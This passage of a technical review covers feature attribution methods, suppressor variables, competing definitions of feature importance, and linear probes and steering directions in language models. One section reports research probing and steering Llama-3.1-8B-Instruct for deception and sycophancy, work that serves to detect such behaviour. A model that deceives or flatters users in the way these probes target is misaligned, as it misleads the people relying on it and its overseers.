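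The encoding matters, probably because integrated gradients measures each pixel's value from a baseline, which is usually zero. In a linear model, a pixel's score is its weight times its difference from that baseline. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1 scores 0.9. After inversion its value is 0.1, and an equivalent model gives it a weight of −1, so it scores −0.1. The picture and the decision are unchanged, but the size of the score has fallen by a factor of nine. This happens because inversion moves the zero point. Changing only a feature's units would leave its score the same.

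A second experiment in *Feature salience* varied the lightness of whole pictures, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with colours split into hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the class-linked version depended heavily on lightness, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

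Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, and the results differed little between the three kinds of training. A darkened picture is as strong a clue to "animal" as a lightened one is to "vehicle", so a method that tracked class information should have raised the channel's score in both cases. Deconvolution did so, and only for the class-linked networks. But it had not made a similar distinction with the watermarks, so this success may not carry over to other data.

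### What a highlighted region means

In the two-feature model, a high score at least shows that the function depends on the feature. The watermark results make this inference weaker for image models, because visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, explained far more of the scores than the watermark's role in training did. A highlighted region may contain a feature that carries the target, a suppressor, or merely something bright. A region with low scores may still contain a useful feature, since the inverted pictures show that such a feature can score low because its pixel values are close to zero.

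Salience also casts doubt on some earlier evidence for attribution methods. Lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue in brain scans, and so do the artificial lesions in Oliveira and colleagues' benchmark. A method that highlights whatever stands out would find many of them without revealing anything about the network. *Feature salience* recommends benchmarks in which the informative features blend in with the rest of the image.

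The conclusion may not extend to every model or method, because both experiments used small networks with three convolutional layers and five attribution methods in their default settings. A different baseline might change the results for integrated gradients, because its scores depend strongly on distance from zero. The researchers also didn't measure how much importance the cats and dogs received, so the animals may have scored higher than the watermark in some pictures.

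Signed scores might have separated class-linked watermarks from balanced ones better than the absolute scores that were used. A class-linked watermark should push the prediction towards "dog" in pictures of both animals, whereas the effect of a balanced one should depend more on what it covers. However, a suppressor can also have a consistent sign, as the weights in the running example show. Independent replication would also help, since Stefan Haufe co-authored all the benchmark studies described here, including the one that introduced PatternLocal.

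Accuracy distinguished the networks trained with a class-linked watermark from those trained on the balanced version much more clearly than the attribution maps did. When the watermark was no longer linked to the class, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 in the networks that had relied on it, but hardly changed in those trained on the balanced version. This test requires someone to suspect the watermark in advance and to have pictures in which it isn't linked to the class. It detects reliance on a class-linked feature, but it can't show whether the other networks subtracted the watermark or ignored it.

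## Whether a suppressor counts as important

The benchmarks with known answers counted an attribution method as wrong whenever it highlighted a suppressor. This scoring assumes that an important feature must be associated with the target. Other researchers think an explanation should cover whatever the model uses, which includes the suppressor when the model uses it to cancel noise.

### Importance as association with the target

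Wilming and colleagues proposed the association criterion along with their 64-pixel benchmark. Haufe and colleagues state it as the statistical association property, by which a significantly nonzero score implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. The property doesn't require every dependent feature to get a nonzero score, so a method that scored every feature zero would have it. It therefore can't be all that users need, and Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. It also doesn't limit a score's sign or size. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with their body mass index (BMI). Under ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI still counted as evidence against diabetes, because these values are partly based on comparisons between patients with the same blood sugar readings. BMI is associated with diabetes, so these scores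 don't violate the property, but they could easily mislead a doctor.

The main argument for the property is that people already read scores as if it held. "Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, suggests that a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to diagnose flu can decide whether to trust the diagnosis. But sex may get a high score only because a marker for a disease has a different baseline in men and women, as blood pressure does across ages in the earlier example. Wilming and colleagues point out that a clinician could then wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease. A doctor who knows that a highlighted variable has no such link might make the opposite mistake by rejecting a model that works correctly.

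However, a list that leaves out suppressors also leaves out ways the model can fail. In the running example, the input (1.5, 0.5) gives an output of 0.7, so the model predicts +1. Someone who could tamper only with x2 could reverse the prediction by raising x2 to 1, which would lower the output to −0.1. An engineer who protected only the features associated with the target would leave x2 exposed. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output may be useful for purposes such as debugging.

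### Importance as use by the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base the opposing view on causation. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. An analyst can change one of those numbers and leave the rest alone, so its effect on the output is well defined even if nobody knows how the true characteristics affect one another.

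Janzing and colleagues give an example in which two binary features are always equal, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, because the value of either one determines the other. Marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Janzing and colleagues accept only the marginal result, since the function doesn't depend on the second feature. By the same standard, a suppressor should get a nonzero score, because the function does depend on it.

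Wilming and colleagues object that correlated features can't vary independently in the real data. Changing one alone produces inputs the model may never receive, so it reveals little about how the model behaves in its intended setting. Haufe and colleagues' doubt about the word "use" also applies here. Suppose that coaching adds 5 points to the test scores of one group of job applicants without making them better at the job. A good hiring model subtracts 5 points from that group's scores. It uses group membership, but deleting that input would give the coached applicants an unfair advantage.

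These objections limit what one can conclude from a score, but they don't refute the claim that the function depends on the suppressor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns that confusing attribution with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Janzing and colleagues' argument establishes the effect of changing an input on the program's output, not on a patient or a job applicant.

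### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. It describes the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data, and gives an example in favour of each.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on the lending site LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score in turn, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked by marginal SHAP. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP score equals the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Marginal SHAP is still the more useful score for an applicant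 who wants a different decision from the same model, but changing a suppressor won't make the applicant any more likely to repay.

For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP, which spreads credit across such groups, ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did.

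A method can be true to the data in this sense and still lack the statistical association property. Conditional SHAP accounts for correlations among the features but not for their associations with the target, and it gave the suppressor a score of −0.21 in the running example. The gene experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because once a model has the 40 genes that determine the response, no other gene can cancel any of the remaining noise.

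Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not BMI. When they included BMI in the explanation, it got some of the credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value controversial.

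### Strong relevance and Markov blankets

Researchers who study feature selection, the problem of choosing which features to give a model, had already debated what makes a feature relevant. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, considered a definition that amounts to the association criterion and noted that it fails on problems like exclusive-or, described below. They proposed two degrees of relevance instead:

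- A feature is strongly relevant if learning its value can change the probability of the target even when one knows all the other features.
- A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but can change that probability when one knows only some of the others, or none.

By this definition, the suppressor x2 is strongly relevant, because once x1 is known, the value of x2 changes the probability that z is +1. The noisy copy of the model's output, x3, is only weakly relevant, because it predicts the target by itself but adds no information to x1 and x2. The association criterion instead accepts x3 and rejects x2.

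Strong relevance is closely connected to the Markov blanket, a set of features that makes all the others unnecessary for predicting the target. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) describes how to read the blanket from a causal diagram. The blanket consists of the target's direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other direct causes of those effects (its spouses). In the breakfast example, diabetes and carbohydrate intake are both direct causes of the glucose reading, so carbohydrate intake is a spouse of diabetes. A suppressor typically enters the blanket as a spouse.

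Tsamardinos and Aliferis, in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, linked this blanket to Kohavi and John's definition for data whose independences all follow from the causal diagram. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) extended the result by proving that the strongly relevant features are exactly the smallest Markov blanket, provided that noise makes every combination of feature values possible. The running example meets this condition because its noise is Gaussian. Exact duplicates violate this condition. If a dataset contained x2 twice, neither copy would be strongly relevant, because a model could drop either one, but not both.

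Nilsson and colleagues also define a feature as relevant to a particular classifier if replacing its value with a fresh draw from the data sometimes changes the classifier's decision. If a model outputs the correct probabilities, the features whose replacement changes its output are exactly the strongly relevant ones, so Janzing and colleagues' criterion selects the same features as strong relevance does. But a strongly relevant feature may not affect a yes-or-no decision. For example, a feature may move the probability of a disease between 0 and 50%, but the best guess remains "no disease" whatever its value.

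Information theory expresses the same distinction in numbers. Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when one learns another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The target z starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In the running example,

I(x2; z) = 0
I(x1; z) = 0.486
I(x1, x2; z) = 0.824

Given x1, the suppressor therefore provides 0.824 − 0.486 = 0.338 bits, although it provides none by itself.

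### The exclusive-or problem

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) shows two scatter plots. In the first, a feature that is useless alone improves the prediction from another feature, as a suppressor does. In the second, two features are each useless alone but together separate the classes. This illustrates exclusive-or, in which the target depends on whether two binary features match.

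With values of +1 and −1, this is the earlier problem in which the target z is the product of two independent features, g and h. Each has zero mutual information with z but provides a full bit once the other is known, so both fail the association criterion. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are both associated with the target and found by an ordinary attribution method. This would correctly select x1 in the running example, but here it would select nothing, even for a perfect model.

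A test of one feature at a time can't distinguish h from a suppressor, because it returns zero for both. Adding the other feature in each pair as context doesn't distinguish them either, because both then become informative. Testing g and h together would show that the pair predicts the target, but x1 and x2 also predict it as a pair.

Even complete data on all three variables may not be enough to identify a suppressor. Suppose that z is a secret message, h is a random key, and a sender transmits g = z·h. The receiver recovers the message by computing g·h. The key was chosen independently of the message and is used only to undo the scrambling, so it works like a suppressor, with multiplication in place of subtraction. Yet the data are identical to those in the original exclusive-or problem, with the same four combinations of g, h and z each occurring a quarter of the time. We need the causal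 diagram to tell whether h helps to determine z or only scrambles a signal that came from z.

Wilming and colleagues, who support the association criterion, acknowledge that in some image problems the information may lie entirely in dependencies between features, and they left a definition for such cases to later work. The later tetromino benchmark makes an exception to the criterion in practice, because its exclusive-or task counts both shapes as correct answers although no single pixel in them is associated with the class.

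Martin and Haufe go further and stop measuring importance one feature at a time. Their cc-Shapley method uses the causal diagram to separate the two cases. When z is +1, it gives g and h a score of 0.5 each if they cause the target. In the encryption example, it gives 0.5 to the transmitted signal g and 0 to the key h.

This solution changes the criterion from statistical association with the target to a suitable causal connection with it. In the original exclusive-or problem, cc-Shapley gives nonzero scores to features that are independent of the target, which violates the statistical association property. Martin and Haufe's proof that their method has this property assumes that features are independent of the target only when the causal diagram implies it. The exclusive-or problem violates that assumption.

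### Dependence on the choice of features

Whether a feature is a suppressor also depends on the other features. In the smallest case, where x1 = z + n and x2 = n, suppose an analyst keeps x2 but replaces x1 with u = x1 − x2. Since u equals z exactly, x2 gets a weight of zero and is no longer relevant in any sense. As with partial regression, the subtraction now happens when the data are prepared, not inside the model.

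Something similar could happen with the disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. If a hospital records how far each reading is from the average for the patient's age, the model may not need age.

In the running example, the noises match only partly, so the weight on x2 varies with the new feature:

| Feature used alongside x2 | Best weight on x2 |
|---|---|
| x1 | −1.6 |
| x1 − x2 | −0.6 |
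| x1 − 1.6·x2 | 0 |
| x1 − 2·x2 | +0.4 |

All four rules compute x1 − 1.6·x2. In the last row, the new feature subtracts too much, so the model has to add some of x2 back.

The association criterion is more stable here, because x2 remains independent of z whatever feature accompanies it. But its results also change when an analyst replaces the features themselves. In the exclusive-or problem, neither g nor h is associated with the target, but their product g·h is, and the product alone is enough for a model to predict the target. In a linear example from Guyon and Elisseeff, two features have class averages of −1 and +1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so each predicts the class with 84.1% accuracy. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces one feature with 92.1% accuracy and another that is independent of the class. The number of features associated with the target falls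 from two to one, although the total information is unchanged.

### Which question each definition answers

The definitions give different results because they correspond to different questions. The table shows their results for the optimal model in the running example, the noisy copy x3 that this model does not use, and the exclusive-or features.

| Definition | Question | x1 | x2 | x3 | g and h |
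|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical association | Does the feature predict the target by itself? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Use by the model | Can changing this input alone change the output? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong relevance | Does the feature add information about the target given all the others? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causal connection, as in cc-Shapley | Does the diagram connect the feature to the target without a collider between them? | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the diagram |

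The features the model uses here are the strongly relevant ones only because the model is optimal. A badly trained model that outputs x1 alone doesn't use x2, even though x2 is strongly relevant.

Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different answers. A developer who wants to delete unnecessary inputs needs to know which ones affect the output, and should keep x2. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs features associated with it, and should not report x2. A regulator asking whether a protected attribute, such as sex, unfairly affects hiring needs more than either answer, because an effect on the output could mean that the model exploits the attribute or corrects for it, and an association with job performance doesn't show whether the model uses the attribute at all.

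## What linear probes on language models pick up

A linear probe on a language model may have thousands of features, one for each activation at some layer, so researchers seldom examine its weights one at a time. They usually treat the weights as a direction in the space of activations. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, they may call its weights a truth direction. They can use it to detect true statements or to steer the model, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

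Detection and steering can require different directions. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) distinguish the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes from the direction that moves an activation from one class to the other. A probe's weights give the first direction, and the pattern corresponds to the second. The two directions are the same if everything else the model represents is at right angles to the property of interest, and differ otherwise.

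### Why the weights tilt

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a diagram to explain why a linear probe's weights can tilt away from the direction of the feature it detects. In the diagram, the direction for truth isn't perpendicular to the direction for another feature that varies independently of truth. A probe along the truth direction would therefore also pick up some of the other feature. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, reduces this interference by turning the weights away from the other feature. This makes the probe more accurate, but its weights no longer point along the truth direction.

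The running example has the same geometry if x1 and x2 are two activations and z is the truth of a statement. Truth lies along (1, 0). The best weights, (1, −1.6), are perpendicular to the noise that the activations share, which puts them 58 degrees away from the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark propose using the difference-in-means direction instead, which runs from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones. In the running example this is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. They also prove how it relates to logistic regression. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the data are unlimited, the weights of logistic regression satisfy

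w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of true and false statements. This is the earlier formula w ∝ N⁻¹a, with the difference in means in the role of the pattern. The two directions are the same if, for example, the noise is equally strong in every direction.

Marks and Tegmark keep the factor Σ⁻¹ when they test a probe on the kind of statement it was trained on, because cancelling the noise makes it more accurate there. When they test it on other kinds of statement, where the noise may differ, they use the plain difference in means.

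When a real dataset has fewer statements than activations, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples nearest this boundary determine it, so the weights may reflect accidents of the sample as well as noise that the activations really share.

### Steering with each direction

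To compare the directions, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They then gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement about the meaning of a Spanish word. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of that statement, or subtracted it, and measured the change in the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

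On LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression probe had an effect of only 0.13 from false to true and 0.19 from true to false, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the difference-in-means probe. The two probes had classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
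| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On the 70B model, the difference in means does slightly better for the cities data in one direction and slightly worse in the other, so the large gap on the 13B model doesn't hold across models.

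Part of the gap may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. They chose each length so that adding the direction would move the probe's own output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. In the running example, this means adding (2, 0) along the difference in means or (0.56, −0.90) along the weights. Both raise x1 − 1.6·x2 by 2, but the second raises x1 by only 0.56, which is 28% of the distance between the classes, and lowers x2 by almost two standard deviations. In general, this percentage is the square of the cosine between the weights and the difference in means. The cosine is 0.53 here, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

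Whether the shorter movement matters depends on what the later layers compute. If they compute x1 − 1.6·x2, both changes have the same effect. If they use x1 alone, steering along the weights has 28% of the effect of the other change. The weak steering on the 13B model therefore suggests that its later layers don't combine the activations as the probe does. This result doesn't show whether the probe was cancelling real noise or fitting chance patterns in the sample.

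### How far the weights tilt in practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the tilt in 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two language models. They saved each model's activations while it solved problems step by step, then inserted each saved set into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. The probes predict from the saved activations whether inserting them makes the answer correct.

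The pattern and the difference in means pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees). By the calculation above, steering along weights with a cosine of 0.30 would cover 9% of the distance between the class averages.

Some of this tilt may come from differences in scale between activations rather than from noise cancellation. If two uncorrelated activations predict the target equally well, but one has ten times the standard deviation of the other, the pattern is proportional to (10, 1) and the weights to (0.1, 1), because the weights compensate for scale. The cosine between the pattern and the weights is then 0.20, even though neither activation is a suppressor.

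Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar versions of the weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the pattern. So the weights depend more on the sample than the pattern does, but most of their tilt recurs. This is only moderate evidence that the tilt is systematic, because any two versions share three-quarters of their training questions.

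Other probes tilt much less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference in means for compassion and honesty. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. Researchers therefore have to measure the tilt for each probe, which takes little work once they have the activations.

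### Large weights on quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examine another reason for misleading weights. They use regression probes, which predict a quantity instead of a class, and describe the activations by their principal components. These are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, so each gets its weight independently of the others:

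w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a ridge penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

The division by σ² gives a large weight to any direction that varies little, or is "quiet", unless its covariance with the target is smaller still. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically about

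σ·s / √n

where s is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of s/(σ√n), which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful direction with a variance of 1 and a real covariance of 0.3 with the target gets a weight of 0.3. A useless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.0001, but dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives it a weight of about 1.1. The useless direction barely changes any prediction, but it affects the direction of the weight vector more than the useful one does. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to each variance, which reduces the weights to about 0.13 and 0.0001.

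Emneby and colleagues tested this reasoning on two networks. One was a small transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the transformer has to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities were the probe's target, and their correct values can be calculated exactly.

The other network was Llama-2-7B, and the target was a named person's birth year. The researchers used prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", for which the model's next digit gives the decade. To test a direction, they replaced the component along it in the activations for one person with the component from another person's prompt. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its answer should change to the other person's decade.

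They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the results of such interventions. In the table, probe error is the squared error in predicting the target, and intervention error is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output after the intervention.

| Network | Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
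|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predicted their targets best on the data used to fit them, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved the error to 7.1, which still means typically missing the correct decade by 2.7 decades.

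These interventions only test changes of a normal size. In Llama-2-7B, activations for different people differ very little along the least-squares direction, so a typical swap there moved the activations less than a tenth as far as a swap along the ridge direction. A larger change might have had an effect, but it would have produced activations that the network never normally has. To check for a useful direction among the low-variance ones, the researchers ran DAS on only the 100 principal components with the largest least-squares weights. DAS found no direction that changed the output appreciably.

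### Choosing the ridge penalty

As the penalty grows, λ/n outweighs every variance in the formula, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a two-class target, the weights then point along the difference-in-means direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a similar family of directions for classification, with a "probe end" where the penalty is small and a "mean-difference end" where it is large.

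The best direction for steering may lie between these two extremes. In Llama-2-7B, as Emneby and colleagues increased the penalty, the intervention error fell and then rose again, while the probe error rose throughout. The rise in intervention error may come from the directions with the highest variance. The top principal component has a variance of 25,570, so even if it were unrelated to birth years, its chance covariance with them would typically be about 1.8. With a very large penalty, the regression effectively stops dividing covariances by variances, so chance covariances like this one affect the probe direction more. The ridge direction that worked best for steering largely ignored this component.

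Researchers normally choose the penalty that predicts best on new data. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the one that works best in interventions, as they did for the table. They picked the best of about a dozen penalties by the same measure they report, which gives the ridge probes an advantage over least squares. But each candidate probe was fitted only to predict the target, so the chosen probe's closeness to the DAS direction isn't simply a result of the selection.

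### Suppression or chance

True suppression can also put a large weight on a low-variance direction. The principal components of the running example are roughly (0.98, 0.21), with a variance of 2.09, and (0.21, −0.98), with a variance of 0.16. Their covariances with z are 0.98 and 0.21, so their weights are 0.47 and 1.31, and the low-variance component gets almost three times the weight of the high-variance one. Principal components are uncorrelated and can't cancel noise in each other, so the benefit of subtracting x2 appears as a small but nonzero covariance between the low-variance component and the target.

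As with mental tests, new data can usually distinguish noise cancellation from chance, because a chance covariance doesn't repeat. The weight that a chance covariance produces also shrinks as the number of examples grows.

By this test, chance strongly affected the Llama-2-7B probe. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on the examples used to fit it and 0.38 on the held-out examples. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

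Chance doesn't seem to explain all of this, however. Chance alone would put about 11 components outside that range, and there were 120. A textbook approximation for least squares also gives an estimate of the underlying error, which is the error a linear probe would have with unlimited data. With 4,096 components and 6,400 examples, the error on the training data should be about 0.36 times the underlying error, and the error on new data should be the underlying error divided by 0.36. The training error of 0.05 and the new-data error of 0.38 both give an underlying error of about 0.14, half the ridge probe's 0.28. The penalty that worked best for steering therefore seems to remove real information about birth years along with the chance weights.

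The running example has the same trade-off. The ridge penalty applied earlier brings the weights closer to the truth direction but reduces accuracy from 95.2% to 89.4%. Ridge regression shrinks the weight on a suppressor whether or not the suppressor is useful.

The small transformer doesn't fit either explanation neatly. The researchers used every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. When they held some sequences back, the least-squares probe's error on those was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.0004 against 0.0049). The least-squares weights did capture a pattern that held in the held-out sequences, as a suppressor's would, but interventions along them had almost no effect.

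About 92% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸. Variation that small could be little more than rounding error in the network's arithmetic, and rounding error can depend on the input in a repeatable way. Emneby and colleagues don't settle where the variation comes from. The probe can use it to make small corrections to what it gets from higher-variance directions, even though the network's output doesn't noticeably depend on it. Accuracy on new data therefore rules out chance as the reason for a weight, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

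This evidence comes from one toy network and one property of one language model. The theory also covers only regression probes, but most probes on language models use logistic regression.

### When the difference in means does worse

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared the two directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high stakes (situations in which the model's actions could have serious consequences) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). Much as Marks and Tegmark did, they asked the model whether a transcript showed the property and recorded how far steering moved its answer towards yes.

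For deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better at detection on unfamiliar data, while the difference in means was better for steering. On real conversations, logistic regression scored a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the difference in means. At twice the normal steering strength, the effect was 0.32 for logistic regression and 1.34 for the difference in means.

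For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The best detector was a difference in means computed at the last token of the reply, while the best steering came from a variant of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Steering with the difference in means was erratic, and at normal strength it moved the model's answer strongly in the wrong direction. But plain logistic regression had almost no effect at any strength, so these results give little support for steering with its weights.

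The choice of tokens may explain the reversal better than the choice of direction. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final word. For steering, Bajwa and Poesio averaged over all the tokens of each reply, which diluted the difference between the classes. They did not steer with the last-token difference in means, which had detected sycophancy best.

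Their results also show that such a test may reveal little about behaviour, because a direction can change how a model labels a transcript without much changing what it writes. When the steered model wrote its own replies, another language model scored them for the behaviour, and the scores usually changed little. On the high-stakes conversations, for example, the largest average score was 2.4 out of 10, up from 1.7 without steering.

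Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that the difference in means was the weakest of four directions for intervention. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. At the end of an incomplete statement such as "The city of Riga is in", they moved the activations towards or away from truth. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one.

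The average effect was 0.155 for the difference in means, 0.411 for a method that separates truth from whether a statement is negated, and 0.439 for the paper's own method, which is trained on every token in a statement. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, also beat the difference in means. The comparison didn't include logistic regression, but the difference in means was clearly not the best method for steering under these conditions.

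This doesn't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the effect by the variation left over in their measurements, so 0.155 isn't on the same scale as 0.77. They also trained the difference in means on the last token of complete statements but intervened before the ending, where the model may represent truth differently or not yet represent it.

### What the difference in means absorbs

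The difference in means includes every average difference between the classes, even those unrelated to the property of interest. Like the pattern, it gives as much credit to x3, the noisy copy of the optimal output described earlier, as to x1, although x3 is redundant. Logistic regression leaves out x3, but it too will use a confounder if that improves its predictions.

Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset, shown in the bottom two rows of their table, contains no labelled facts, only passages of text that end in either a probable or an improbable word. The difference between these classes should have nothing to do with truth as such, yet on the 13B model it steered truth judgments with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. This is probably because truth in the Spanish test statements correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a direction for probable text could pass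 for a truth direction in this test.

The cities statements have a similar problem, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability. In their negations the correlation is −0.63, because the most probable ending of "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Adding the negations therefore cancels part of the difference in probability, and it raised the steering effects on the 13B model from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97. But for number comparisons, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

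For *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered prompts in six ways, each meant to affect a different internal state. In Qwen3-235B, a single direction accounted for 96% of the variation in the six average activation differences, apparently because it reflected whether a prompt had been altered rather than which state the change targeted. The weights of the trained probes were nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average absolute cosine of 0.05. The researchers conclude that the probes found structure that the averages had hidden. That may be right, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the angles alone are weak evidence.

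An unwanted difference between sets of prompts can even make steering backfire. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. A difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Adding this direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, when it should have made the model more cautious. Galeone and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly captured differences in how the prompts were built.

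### Predicting activations from features

Encoding probes are one way to separate a property from its correlates. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual procedure and use ridge regression to predict a network's activations from a list of known features. They then remove one feature at a time, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance in the activations increases.

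An encoding probe is a forward model, so suppressors don't distort its results. In the running example, the target z explains half the variance of x1 and none of x2's. Unlike the pattern, an encoding probe also separates the contributions of correlated features. If it includes both truth and text probability, truth gets credit only for the part of the activations that probability can't explain.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model. In the basic version, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance less than removing the speech sounds did, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the network mainly represents speaker identity.

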